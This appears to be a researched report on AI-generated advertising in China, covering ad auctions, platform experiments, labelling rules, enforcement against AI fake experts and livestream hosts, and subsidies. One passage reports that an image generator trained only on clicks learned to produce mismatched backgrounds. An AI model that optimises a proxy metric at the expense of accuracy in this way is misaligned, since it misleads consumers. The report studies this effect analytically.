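Making more versions of an advertisement raises the chance that one of them scores well, and it helps most when viewers' tastes differ. For example, 3% of younger viewers and 1% of older viewers might click one image, while 1% of younger viewers and 3% of older viewers click another. If the two groups are the same size, either image alone averages a 2% click rate. Showing each group the image it prefers raises the rate to 3% and the score from 40 to 60 yuan.

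Platforms want more data because wrong predictions cost them money. If the true click rate of the new image is still 2%, the platform has turned away an advertisement worth 45 yuan to show one worth 40.

The last row of the table shows how a misleading image can win the slot, since the formula doesn't measure whether a claim is true. The image exaggerates what the cream does, so more people click, though some leave when they read the product page. The rival would get the slot back only if the purchase rate fell below 3.75%. If buyers discover the lie only after paying, the ad does even better, because the lie can raise both the click rate and the purchase rate.

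Platforms can correct for this. *Marginal Expected Revenue* lists systems that add other goals to the score or set limits on relevance and quality. Platforms can also change what counts as a sale. Kuaishou offers a placement product that aims at "net transactions" (净成交), which normally means sales after refunds. The product's share of spending on e-commerce marketing rose from 28.0% in the second quarter of 2026 to 34.7% in the third, according to *快手三季报B面* (2026), an analysis of the results by the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Such a measure makes deception less profitable when it ends in a refund, but a sale still counts as a success if the customer never notices the deception or never bothers to return a cheap cream.

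The incentive is worse where advertisers pay per click, because the basic score is then only the click rate times the bid. One remedy is for software to adjust the bid, within set limits, to the chance of a purchase. If an advertiser offers 2 yuan a click and the average purchase rate is 5%, the software bids 3 yuan for a user whose predicted rate is 7.5%.

### Feeding the results back

Platforms then use clicks and purchases to improve their prediction models and, increasingly, the software that makes the advertisements. A click does not show which part of the advertisement prompted it. *Generative Modeling with Multi-Instance Reward Learning for E-commerce Creative Optimization* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the shopping platform JD.com, describes a model that estimates how much the title, the image and the highlighted selling points each contributed.

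An advertiser needs about 21,000 views of each version of an advertisement to reliably tell a click rate of 2.4% from one of 2%, by the standard formula for comparing two rates. Testing a thousand versions would take 21 million views. Platforms reduce the number of views needed with "multi-armed bandit" software, which gives every version some views and quickly moves traffic towards those that do well. Even so, a small agency with a few thousand visitors cannot learn much this way, however good its image model is.

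Predicting how well an advertisement will do is, alone, a poor substitute for testing it. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes an experiment at Meta, the American owner of Facebook, in which a model scored 50 versions of an advertisement before real users saw them. The version it scored highest finished 43rd in the test with users. The top six were all human drafts that AI had refined, and the best of them got 45.1% more engagement than the best purely human version. Comparing only the best version from each group favours the group with more entries, so the 45.1% is weak evidence of how a typical AI version performs.

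### How well the advertisements perform in live tests

The most informative Chinese study is *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), in which Chen, Feng and colleagues aimed to train a model to make product images that people click on. Most of them work at JD.com, though they describe the test site only as "a well-known e-commerce platform".

The team began with an open model that handles text and images, and trained it on 1.2 million e-commerce examples. They then trained a judge model to predict which of two images of the same product drew more clicks, using 1.15 million pairs. It was right in 58.6% of the test pairs, while general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-4o, scored roughly the 50% that guessing would give. Finally, a generator model wrote two background descriptions for each of 32,000 products, and an image model drew both.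 The judge chose one image, and the team adjusted the generator to make descriptions like the one behind it more likely.

The live test ran for a week in 44 product categories and collected more than 10 million views. Images from the tuned generator had a click rate 7.4% higher than images from the same model before tuning. The gain was 9.5% for beauty products and 3.2% for digital goods. In a separate test with over 60 million views, adding the tuned images raised the click rate by 2%.

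This evidence comes from the company, and the 7.4% compares AI with AI, so it does not show that the images beat a photographer's. The 2% is closer to what a platform gains by adding the tool, but the team gives no margin of error for it and reports no sales or refunds for either test. The gains are also much smaller than the one in the skin-cream example. A 7.4% improvement would lift that advertisement from 40 yuan to about 43, and a 2% improvement to 40.8, so it would still lose to the rival at 45. Gains of this size change the result only in close auctions, but a large platform runs a huge number of those.

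The same study contains the best evidence on what happens when a model is trained only to attract clicks. Advertising professionals judged whether the background suited the product in 1,000 images. Before tuning, 84.2% passed. After five rounds of training on clicks alone, 59.7% passed, because the model had learned, for example, that sporty backgrounds attract clicks and might put them behind cosmetics. With an added training objective that tied the background to the product, 79.8% passed. A mismatched background is not necessarily a false claim, but mismatches became more common even though no one had instructed the model to mislead. The team had people screen the images before the live test.

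*Creative4U* (2025) describes a month-long test on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, of a model that chooses among existing images rather than generating new ones. Compared with bandit software, the model raised the click rate by 1.32% and revenue per thousand views by 1.34% when the platform's usual ranking system made the final choice.

The *Interactor* test covered more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million views on a platform that the paper does not name. The new descriptions raised advertising revenue by 0.74%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13% to 1.40%, and the company put the system into general use in late May 2026. The system replaced an older source of descriptions, so the test measures the improvement over earlier software, not the total effect of AI. For a sense of scale, 0.74% of the 17.9 billion yuan that Kuaishou earned from online marketing in the third quarter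 of 2026 would be about 130 million yuan.

The Tencent Research Institute's report describes much larger gains for individual customers. One advertiser of online novels had a 47% higher conversion rate with AI-made videos than with others, and a game company's click rate rose by 19%. Because the sellers of the tools selected these customers and the report describes no control group, the large randomised tests are a better guide to what an ordinary advertiser can expect.

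### What happens when viewers know

Researchers at New York University and Emory University tested the effect of disclosing AI use in advertisements on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and apps. Advertisements made entirely by AI had a click rate up to 19% higher than those made by human experts, while human designs modified by AI did no better than the originals. Disclosing the use of AI cut the click rate by 31.5%, according to *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025), a summary by NYU's Stern School of Business.

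According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, a news report on the study, the last figure compares labelled advertisements with unlabelled ones made by people. If the labelled advertisements were otherwise as attractive as the fully AI-made ones, the label reduced their clicks by even more, about 42%.

In the skin-cream auction, a 31.5% loss of clicks would reduce the click rate from 2% to 1.37% and the score from 40 yuan to about 27. An advertiser who labels honestly while competitors do not would lose most auctions. If every AI-made advertisement carried a label, the disadvantage would be smaller, since many competitors would share it. The experiment cannot show how large the effect would be on Douyin or Taobao, where users might get used to labels they see all day. It also cannot show whether people who skip a labelled advertisement buy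 the product anyway.

*AI in disguise* (2025), a study of display advertisements, found that AI-generated images drew more clicks than human-made ones, but only when they did not look like AI. Viewers took intense colours as a sign of AI and large faces as a sign of human work, although AI produced larger faces. An advertiser could therefore gain by making AI images harder to recognise, even though labelling rules are meant to help viewers recognise them.

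Disclosing the use of AI does not always measurably lower people's opinion of an advertisement. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, 614 people rated health messages on seven-point scales. Messages with an AI label scored between 0.16 points lower and 0.18 points higher than messages with a health authority's label, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the study measured opinions, not clicks, and the messages were not selling anything. People may mind AI less when they have no reason to suspect a sales trick. The Google experiment is therefore more relevant to commercial advertising.

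### How much of Chinese advertising uses AI

Nobody has published a reliable national figure for spending on AI-made advertisements. SAMR's revenue total covers all advertising, as does the 17.1% revenue growth that the Beijing News reported for leading companies and institutions in the first quarter of 2026. The available figures for AI-made advertisements come from companies that sell the tools.

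In an article on Kuaishou's e-commerce tools, 每日经济新闻 reports that the platform's average daily spending on AI-made short-video advertisements was 20% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. More than 90% of clients used fully automated placement tools, and more than 90% of spending went through them. These figures do not show how many advertisements AI made, because the tools can also place videos shot by film crews. Without an amount in yuan, the 20% increase does not show what share of spending went to AI-made advertisements.

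AI also gives companies more to advertise. The average number of short dramas active on Kuaishou each day grew by more than 350% between January and September 2026, partly because AI made them cheaper to produce. Marketing spending by the content industry more than doubled from a year earlier. Some of that money pays for ordinary advertisements for AI-made entertainment, which people measuring AI adoption could easily confuse with AI-made advertisements.

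The advertising agency BlueFocus (蓝色光标) reported in 2025 that it used AI in over 95% of its types of work. Its AI produces copy and video scripts at a level of "60 to 80 points" out of 100, which staff then improve. A company that uses AI for a first draft and one that publishes AI-made videos without reviewing them would both count as adopters.

Tencent's marketing revenue rose 19% to 43.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 李 (2026) reported in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, an article for the financial newspaper 科创板日报. Tencent attributes the growth partly to better AI for targeting and recommendation, but the figure includes every advertisement it sold. The marketing business's gross margin fell five percentage points to 52%, which Tencent attributes to the cost of running AI and of short-drama content. Tencent's capital spending, mainly on AI infrastructure for the whole group, reached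 81.4 billion yuan in the quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Few advertising companies could afford comparable infrastructure, so most will rent their AI from a platform that also sells them advertising space.

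## 2025 to June 2026: labels for AI content and action against deceptive AI advertisements

The deep synthesis provisions required labels on AI content that could confuse the public, but did not specify their wording, size or duration. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies filled much of this gap with the labelling measures, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025). They signed the document on 7 March and released it on 14 March. An English translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses the later date. The measures, which determine who has to label what, took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard for what the labels look like, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (GB 45438—2025).

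SAMR did not sign the measures. Article 13 leaves enforcement to the cyberspace, telecom, police and broadcasting authorities, which can impose penalties only under other laws and rules. The Cyberspace Administration calls the measures a "normative document", so, like the Opinions, they cannot create fines.

### The visible label and the metadata label

The visible label on a video must be a line of text containing "人工智能" or "AI" together with "生成" (generated) or "合成" (synthesised), so "AI生成" is enough. The text must appear in the opening frame, at an edge or corner, and stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. The characters' height must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. In a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide, that is 54 pixels, or about 3.5 millimetres on a phone screen seven centimetres wide.

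Labels in the middle and at the end of a video are optional, so someone who looks away for the first two seconds of a 30-second advertisement can miss the only label in the picture. The rules for still images are the same, apart from the timing. Audio must include either a spoken notice or the Morse code rhythm for "AI" (short-long, short-short), which few listeners are likely to recognise.

The visible label is required only where the output could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's list of typical cases covers most AI-made video advertisements, because it includes tools that turn text or pictures into video and tools that synthesise faces and voices.

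The metadata label is a short string of text inside the file, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). Software can read it, but viewers normally don't see it. The main entries for the skin-cream video with the artificial dermatologist would be as follows.

| Entry | When the video service creates the file | After the app publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI status | 1 (AI-generated) | 1 |
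| Producer | Name or code of the video service | Unchanged |
| Production number | The service's unique number for this video | Unchanged |
| Distributor | Same as the producer | Name or code of the app |
| Distribution number | Same as the production number | The app's unique number for this video |

Two spare metadata entries can hold security information, such as a digital signature that reveals tampering, but companies do not have to use them. Watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture itself, are also optional. The Cyberspace Administration said they were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Making watermarks optional is a significant concession for advertising, because a good watermark can survive editing, while metadata is easily lost.

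### From the generating tool to the viewer's screen

The skin-cream video starts out with both labels because the video service has to add them. Any file the service lets the studio download must include the visible label.

An advertising studio that wants a clean opening frame can ask the service for a copy without the visible label, so the label can be lost at the first step. Article 9 allows the service to supply this copy if its user agreement makes the studio responsible for labelling and the service keeps a log, including who received the copy, for at least six months. The exception does not cover the metadata label. The Cyberspace Administration presented the exception as a response to industry demand and said that users must declare and label the content before showing it to the public. The log's six-month minimum is much shorter than the three years for which agents and publishers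 must keep their advertising files.

Next, the studio edits the video. Cutting the first two seconds removes the visible label. Exporting the video creates a new file, which keeps the metadata label only if the editing program copies it. Recording the video from a screen loses the metadata. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to offer tools for doing so. Because the article says "maliciously", the studio could excuse a missing label by saying that the software dropped it.

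The company then uploads the video to the app. The app has to check the metadata, offer a labelling function and remind uploaders to declare AI content. It sorts what it receives like this:

| What the app finds | Class | Notice to viewers | AI status in the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| A metadata label stating that AI made the content | Confirmed | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No metadata label, but the uploader declares AI use | Possible | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
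| Neither, but the app detects a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |
| Nothing | None | None | None |

The app places its notice outside the video, so viewers can still see it if the studio has cut off the visible label. But the app relies on the metadata, the uploader's honesty or its own detection software to identify AI content, and the measures set no required accuracy for that software. If the studio has lost the metadata and the company doesn't disclose its use of AI, a realistic AI-generated dermatologist may well reach viewers without any notice. Sellers have a motive not to disclose AI use, since disclosure sharply reduced clicks in the Google experiment.

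The sorting also has an odd result when an honest seller accidentally loses a video's metadata. The seller knows and declares that AI made the video, but the video still gets the notice "may be AI-generated".

Labelling is most reliable when one platform supplies both the AI tool and the advertising slot, because the file does not have to leave the platform's systems. A studio that runs a downloaded model on its own computers still has no duty to add labels when it creates a video, so labelling is least reliable in that case. Article 10 partly closes this loophole by requiring anyone who publishes AI content through a platform to declare it, whichever tool made it. The measures set no fine for uploaders who fail to do so.

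*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, criticises the measures for overlapping duties, uneven standards and a lack of remedies, all of which matter to advertisers. For example, a skin-care company that filmed a real dermatologist could find its video marked as suspected AI, and the measures provide no procedure for contesting the notice. The article also points out that a missing label is legally difficult to connect with an infringement of someone's rights, and recommends that courts not stretch the duty to label too far in such disputes.

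### The first publicised cases

Regulators acted against deceptive AI advertisements before the labels became compulsory. In the spring of 2025, SAMR ordered local offices to look for advertisements that passed AI off as an expert. China Daily (2025) reported that the Cyberspace Administration also began a three-month campaign, which first targeted illegal AI applications and poor labelling, then impersonation, rumours and other abuses.

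One of the first big cases concerned a pain patch called Miaogu Jintie (苗古金贴). Sellers presented a man named Tang Fuzheng as the "56th-generation heir" to a remedy of the Miao people. In April 2025, the state broadcaster's report *“神医”是AI的，“千年秘方”是贴牌货！“苗古金贴”被查* (央视新闻, 2025) revealed that Tang was an AI-generated image. He had an extra finger in one photograph but not in another. Detection software put the likelihood of AI generation at 99%, though such software makes mistakes and the inconsistent hands are better evidence.

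Much of the deception did not require AI. A Beijing company had certified Tang as an heir, and its legal representative offered reporters the same kind of listing for 1,500 yuan. A factory would make the patches for 2.5 yuan a box on orders of at least 5,000, and the flagship shop charged 59 yuan. Over a million people had bought the patches. One buyer, who had seen an advertisement promising a cure for fluid on the knee, said the condition got worse.

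The market regulator in Xiamen's Jimei district made the sellers take down their product links and opened a case for suspected false promotion and fake orders. SAMR's list of ten typical cases on 16 October 2025 included a company that had used the same "56th-generation heir" in its advertising. The company had advertised a medical device without approval and used invented characters to mislead consumers. It was fined 1.2 million yuan, according to the law firm newsletter *China TMT* (Bird & Bird, 2025). The maximum for an ordinary false advertisement with no clear fee is 1 million yuan, so if the regulator applied the false-advertising article, it either set the fine as a multiple of a known advertising fee or treated the case as serious.

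SAMR's list also included a company that had imitated a famous presenter in livestreams and short videos to sell an ordinary food as a treatment. This matches a case that Beijing's regulator had announced the day before as the city's first case of false AI advertising. Consumers had complained about a video that appeared to show Li Zimeng, a news presenter on China Central Television, recommending fish oil. Press reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake TV Host Used in Deceptive Health Product Ads in Beijing* (2025) describe face-swapping and a synthetic voice. The regulator in Haidian district had dealt with the case in June 2025 and fined the company 200,000 yuan, the minimum for a false advertisement when the advertising fee is unclear or very low.

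Sellers also used AI to imitate Yu Donglai, the founder of a popular supermarket chain. Douyin banned more than 1,000 accounts for this, and the authorities in Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). A fine below 200,000 yuan suggests that the regulator knew the advertising fee, reduced the penalty or relied on another law.

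| Figure | What the company sold | Fine | Reported violation | Missing label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Fuzheng, an invented healer | Pain patches, a medical device | 1.2 million yuan | Deceptive characters and claims, no approval | Not a reported ground |
| Li Zimeng, a real presenter | Fish oil, an ordinary food | 200,000 yuan | False advertisement with medical claims | Not a reported ground |
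| Yu Donglai, a real businessman | Not reported | 150,000 yuan plus illegal gains | Impersonation for marketing | Not a reported ground |

The new labels are very unlikely to have played a part in these cases. Xiamen opened its investigation in April, Haidian acted in June, and the Quanzhou fine was in the news by 8 September, a week after the measures took effect. A label would not have protected the sellers anyway. An "AI生成" label on the fish-oil video would have warned some viewers about the presenter, but the claim that fish oil treats disease would still have been illegal.

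The fines in SAMR's ten published cases were large by the standards of Chinese internet advertising. Regulators handled 22,185 illegal online advertising cases in the first three quarters of 2025 and imposed 111 million yuan in fines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *General Administration of Market Supervision published enforcement actions against illegal online advertising* (2025). That averages about 5,000 yuan a case. SAMR chose the ten cases to make an impression, so they are a poor guide to what a typical seller pays.

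### AI hosts in livestreams

Livestream shopping accounted for more than 4.5 trillion yuan of sales in 2024, nearly a third of all online sales in China. In *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector*, Zhang (2026) reported for the business news service Yicai that more than half of livestream sales now come from merchants' own channels, where AI hosts can sell around the clock at low cost. SAMR and the Cyberspace Administration first regulated such hosts in their livestream e-commerce measures, *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025). They adopted the measures as Order No. 117, dated 18 December 2025, and released them on 7 January 2026. The measures took effect on 1 February.

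Unlike the labelling measures, this is a departmental rule that SAMR can enforce with fines. Under Article 37, a merchant or other operator who sells through an AI-made human figure must label the figure and keep reminding viewers that AI generated it. The continuing reminder is stricter than the two seconds required by the national standard, and it suits livestreams because viewers can join at any time. The operator who manages or uses the figure is liable if its use breaks the law.

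This rule on liability was necessary because the measures define a livestream marketer as a natural person. Operators must verify a human host's identity and professional qualifications before a broadcast, but an AI host has neither.

Article 34 separately prohibits using AI to spread false or misleading commercial information or to impersonate others in promotions. Article 17 requires platforms to prevent this and deal with it. The penalties treat a missing label much more leniently than a lie:

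| Violation | Articles | Penalty from SAMR where no higher law applies |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not label the AI host | 37, 59 | Order to correct; 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the operator refuses or the case is serious |
| The operator uses AI to deceive or impersonate | 34, 62 | The fine for false promotion in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, or for a false advertisement in the Advertising Law |
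| The platform takes no effective measures against such deception | 17, 54 | Order to correct; 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the platform refuses or the case is serious |

Suppose the skin-care company has its artificial dermatologist sell the cream live. If the company omits the label but makes no false claim, an inspector will normally order it to add one, and the company pays no fine if it complies. If the dermatologist promises that the cream will cure eczema, the company faces a fine for deception even with a perfect label. If it also omits the label, it has committed both violations.

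It is less clear whether the stream counts as an advertisement. Under Article 35, it generally does if a person of some influence, other than the seller, recommends the product in their own name or image. This must be a natural person, so an AI host working for the seller does not qualify. But if the company posts a clip from the stream to promote the cream, the clip is generally an advertisement. A lie is punishable either way, because the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers promotion that is not advertising.

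Livestreams also leave better evidence than personalised advertisements. Platforms must keep the recording, viewers' comments and a snapshot of the product page for at least three years after a sale (Article 16), so an inspector can check what the host said and whether the notice stayed on the screen.

Deceptive AI advertising continued despite the rules. The OECD's late May report, *AI-Generated Fake Experts and Scenes Used in Chinese Livestream E-Commerce Deceive Consumers* (2026), describes fake experts, products falsely sold as "medical grade" and AI-made backgrounds that misrepresented where the goods came from. Article 37 covers images and videos of people, so it applies less clearly to an artificial background than to an artificial host. The general labelling measures and the ban on deception still apply to such backgrounds.

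### The April 2026 campaign

On 15 April 2026 SAMR issued a notice on the "ecosystem" of internet advertising, which took effect on 23 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on deepening governance* (2026). The term, which SAMR had not used before, reflects the idea that platforms, advertisers, agents and account holders influence one another, so punishing individual advertisements is not enough. SAMR argued that old problems such as hype and a lack of creativity persisted while new ones, including the abuse of AI and an excessive pursuit of traffic, were becoming more prominent. GMT8 Press' *The State Administration for Market Regulation is comprehensively promoting the governance* reprints SAMR's announcement.

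The notice sets out five lines of work, listed in LexisNexis' *SAMR to Deepen the Governance of the Internet Advertising Ecosystem* (2026):

- improve the system of rules for internet advertising;
- make platforms take more responsibility;
- supervise key sectors and new kinds of business more closely;
- improve monitoring technology and the capacity to enforce the law;
- give more guidance on the values that advertisements convey.

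This is a long-term programme. For quicker results, SAMR added a list of key tasks on 20 April and began a six-month campaign, due to run until about October. The campaign has six priorities: the orientation (导向) of advertisements, livestream selling, AI-generated advertisements, pop-ups, "matrix" advertising and the responsibility of platforms. Orientation means an advertisement's political and moral message, as distinct from its truth. In matrix advertising, a company spreads its message through a network of rented social media accounts. AI makes this cheaper because one tool can produce a slightly different video for every account.

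Platforms must label AI-generated advertisements and intercept illegal content on their own initiative, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on key tasks* (2026). Regulators may punish serious or repeated violations more heavily, and provincial offices must coordinate cases that cross their borders. This matters for online sales because the seller, the studio and the platform are often in different provinces.

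The measures of March 2025 already required platforms to label AI content. Under the campaign, SAMR's local offices, which those measures do not mention, now had to check for labels too, but their powers did not grow to match. They can fine the operator of an unlabelled AI host under the livestream rules. For an unlabelled video elsewhere, they would probably have to show that hiding the use of AI misled consumers, or pass the case to the cyberspace authorities.

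The campaign also overlapped with others.

| Campaign | Agency | Start | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading small print and similar wording in advertisements | SAMR | March 2026 | Six months |
| Order in the internet advertising market | SAMR | April 2026 | Six months |
| False claims for food and health food sold online | SAMR | April 2026 | Six months |
| Improper AI content | Cyberspace Administration | 30 April 2026 | Four months |

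SAMR's notice on the food campaign covers ordinary foods sold as treatments, so a repeat of the fish-oil video would have fallen under two of SAMR's campaigns. The Cyberspace Administration targeted a wider range of material, including disinformation, harm to minors and low-grade AI content that it called "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The agency also planned to check whether AI models were registered and had safety reviews in place.

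澎湃新闻 (The Paper, 2026) reported that SAMR's spokesperson Wang Qiuping called the abuse of AI in internet advertising an increasingly prominent problem at a press conference on 16 June, two days before the height of the "618" shopping festival. Wang wanted the industry to keep developing quickly while regulation stayed orderly. *China tightens platform rules, flags AI-generated ad risks ahead of online sale* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, described AI-generated advertising as a new focus of regulation.

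The problem Wang described was not very new. The description largely repeated SAMR's April announcement, and inspectors had been looking for AI "experts" for more than a year. Neither The Paper nor 戴, who covered the same press conference, reports any figures for how common the abuse was or how fast it was growing. Wang's statement is therefore weak evidence of a trend, though it is good evidence of SAMR's priorities as it prepared to publicise the Opinions.

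### Rankings, statistics and small print

SAMR addressed misleading evidence in a guide for inspectors, issued on 3 June 2026. The guide covers citation advertisements (引证广告), which rely on data, surveys, quotations or other material from someone other than the advertiser. Mok's *Guidelines for Law Enforcement Relating to Cited Content in Advertisements* (2026) gives the same date. ChemLinked's *Guidelines for Law Enforcement on Cited Contents in Advertisements* (2026) gives 12 June, which may be when the text appeared online.

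A draft was open for comment from 12 December 2025 to 12 January 2026. Hogan Lovells (2026) explained that it was meant to make two articles of the Advertising Law easier to apply: the ban on false or misleading content and the requirement that quoted data be accurate and sourced. In its call for comments, SAMR complained about artificially narrow categories and about advertisements that attract attention with large type and disclaim responsibility in small type.

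The first of these practices grew out of a 2023 exemption to the Advertising Law's ban on "best" and similar expressions. SAMR allowed factual claims about sales or market share if they were limited to a particular time and place, and companies then invented categories small enough for them to rank first. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a phone that ranks first among Android models costing 3,000 to 3,500 yuan on one platform during one sale.

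Article 13 of the guide removes the exemption for "best", "first" and similar claims in any of these situations:

- The claim covers an area smaller than a province.
- The product category is narrower than the categories in national or industry classifications.
- The product has no national or industry standard of its own.
- The claim falls outside the 2023 exemption for some other reason.

For example, a dairy can no longer advertise itself as first in sales of "A2 beta-casein fresh milk", because the official classification divides dairy manufacturing only into liquid milk, milk powder and other products. It could still claim first place in national dairy sales for 2025 if it can prove the claim and clearly states the source, region, period and counting method.

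The rule is easy to apply because an inspector only has to look up the category, but it also bars true and useful claims. A company that leads the market for a new kind of product cannot say so until someone writes a standard for it. 李 and colleagues defend this restriction, arguing that a seller who defines the category also decides who the competitors are.

Articles 10 and 11 distinguish between small print that adds information and small print that contradicts the headline claim. The commentary describes a hand wash advertised as effective against 99.9% of bacteria. Small type on the back explained that the figure applied to one species, after a minute's contact with the undiluted product in a laboratory. Making that note larger would not be enough, because it would still contradict what most buyers understand from the front.

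Article 17 of the guide treats data, material and conclusions generated by AI as the advertiser's own evidence, not as a citation. The advertiser must therefore prove any figure a language model writes and cannot cite the model as an outside source. 李 and colleagues conclude that the guide's duties for testing bodies and advertising agents do not extend to the supplier of the AI tool. However, a tool's operator who makes advertisements on commission could still be an agent under the Advertising Law.

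Research firms face more legal risk. When an advertiser pays someone else for a test or survey, the result now counts as a citation and needs a source. A 2018 standard from Shanghai's advertising association had treated such results as the advertiser's own. The firm becomes an advertising agent, with an agent's duties and penalties, if it knew or should have known that the results were for an advertisement. It "should have known" once advertisers have quoted its commissioned work three times. In the second part of their commentary, 李 and colleagues add that a laboratory must have the legal qualifications for its tests. Inspectors already looked for this, but no rule had stated it explicitly. Surveys must use sound methods and representative samples.

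The skin-care company has to name the source in its advertisement if it commissions a proper survey, but Article 18 lets it leave the source out if it uses a figure generated by AI. The rules on labelling AI content still apply. Until an inspector asks for evidence, consumers therefore have less information about the invented figure than about the real one. The AI figure is much riskier for the company, though, because it will have no study to show the inspector.

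## 2025 to June 2026: subsidies for AI advertising and the drafting of a national policy

While SAMR's inspectors were pursuing AI "experts", the agency was also preparing a policy to help the advertising industry grow. AI had been a minor subject in earlier plans for the industry. The national advertising plan for 2021 to 2025, which SAMR published several months before ChatGPT appeared, mentions "artificial intelligence" three times, always in a list with technologies such as big data and cloud computing. SAMR notes that advertisers already use these technologies, encourages them to do so more, and recommends that regulators use them to find illegal advertisements and preserve evidence.

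The plan set targets for training 100,000 people and for opening 10 to 20 research bases on public-interest advertising, but none for AI. It also had no dedicated funding. Advertising companies could apply for existing support for culture, modern services or high technology, and local market regulators were to seek help from the departments in charge of finance, science and industry. Market regulators have little to offer these departments in return, which helps explain why SAMR later wanted other agencies to sign the Opinions.

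### How SAMR prepared the Opinions

SAMR promised the Opinions in the work plan for 2025, *2025年全国广告监管工作要点*. The plan existed by March 2025, when SAMR cited it in a guide, *广告产业“组合式”助企政策指引（2025年）*, so SAMR spent at least 14 months on the Opinions. In the meantime, it used the guide to direct advertising companies to 35 forms of support that they could already use, including tax relief, loans and preferences in government purchasing.

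None of the work plan's 24 items mentions AI. The plan groups the promised Opinions with commitments to reduce companies' burdens and pass on the industry's requests to other departments. The Opinions therefore seem to have begun as general industrial policy, and AI probably became prominent in them during the drafting.

The work plan also required officials to start on the advertising plan for 2026 to 2030. SAMR consulted the public on that plan's direction, objectives, main tasks, major projects and supporting policies from 28 May to 30 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation closes consultation* (2025). The consultation did not cover the Opinions, but the responses may have influenced them too, since SAMR was preparing both documents.

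SAMR held a symposium in Beijing on 29 July 2025 with a theme that nearly matched the title of the Opinions. GMT8 Press' *The State Administration for Market Regulation held a symposium* (2025) summarises a discussion about regional brands and Chinese brands abroad, and does not mention AI.

Beijing's Chaoyang district proposed building an international "digital intelligent advertising" (数智广告) ecosystem in its draft advertising plan for 2025 to 2027. The six agencies later used the same term.

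### AI Plus and AI plus consumption

The strongest push for AI came from outside advertising policy. On 26 August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" programme, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The programme aims to spread AI through six fields, including industry, consumption and public governance. Its targets are for more than 70% of the relevant users to have the new smart devices and AI agents (智能体) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and is unrelated to the "agent" in the Advertising Law.

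The State Council's list of service industries in which to use AI includes business services, the category that contains advertising in China's official industrial classification, but does not name advertising itself. More important for advertising companies, the State Council called for better datasets, shared compute and more public funding for AI. The planning, industry and data agencies had to deliver much of this, and all three signed the Opinions. AI Plus probably made it easier for SAMR to get their signatures, because they could count help for advertising as part of a task they already had.

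The "AI plus consumption" measures came too late to influence the Opinions in the same way. CGTN (2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce and seven other departments released these 17 measures on 18 June 2026. The translation by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, dates the document 9 June, but the six agencies had already issued the Opinions by 8 June. The two policies were prepared in parallel, and both follow AI Plus.

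The consumption measures and the Opinions also support different businesses. Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People* (2026) describes the consumption measures as the demand-side companion to AI Plus. The departments want people to buy AI phones, glasses, cars and robots, and propose trade-in subsidies, cheaper consumer loans and investment from a national AI fund. The Opinions support companies that use AI to sell any product, including ordinary ones such as moisturiser. An advertising company gains from the consumption measures mainly if the makers of AI glasses and robots spend more on advertising.

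### Shanghai's 12 measures

Local governments acted before the Opinions were issued. Shanghai's market regulator signed the most detailed package, *上海市支持人工智能赋能广告业创新发展的若干措施*, on 5 September 2025, four days after the labelling rules took effect. It presented the 12 measures on 9 September at the opening of the city's advertising festival (钱, 2025, *Shanghai unveils new measures to boost AI-powered advertising*).

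| What the company does | Maximum share of the cost | Maximum amount |
|---|---|---|
| Develops an AI agent for advertising | Not stated | 12 million yuan from city and district together |
| Installs an outside company's model on its own systems | 50% | 5 million yuan |
| Buys text and other data for AI development | 30% | 5 million yuan |
| Rents compute | 30%, where the district agrees | 20 million yuan a year |
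| Spends heavily on research | 10% to 50%, where the district agrees | 5 million yuan |
| Builds a model example of AI advertising for others to copy | 20% | 10 million yuan |
| Supplies the first version of a new AI program for advertising | 30% | 20 million yuan |
| Wins the top prize in an AI category at an advertising contest | Not applicable | 100,000 yuan, where the district agrees |

To qualify for the largest grant for an AI agent, a project must be the company's own innovation, already work in the industry and be accepted by the market. These conditions favour established companies over studios that have only an idea. Data and models must come from suppliers unrelated to the buyer, which stops a corporate group from collecting subsidies on sales between its own companies.

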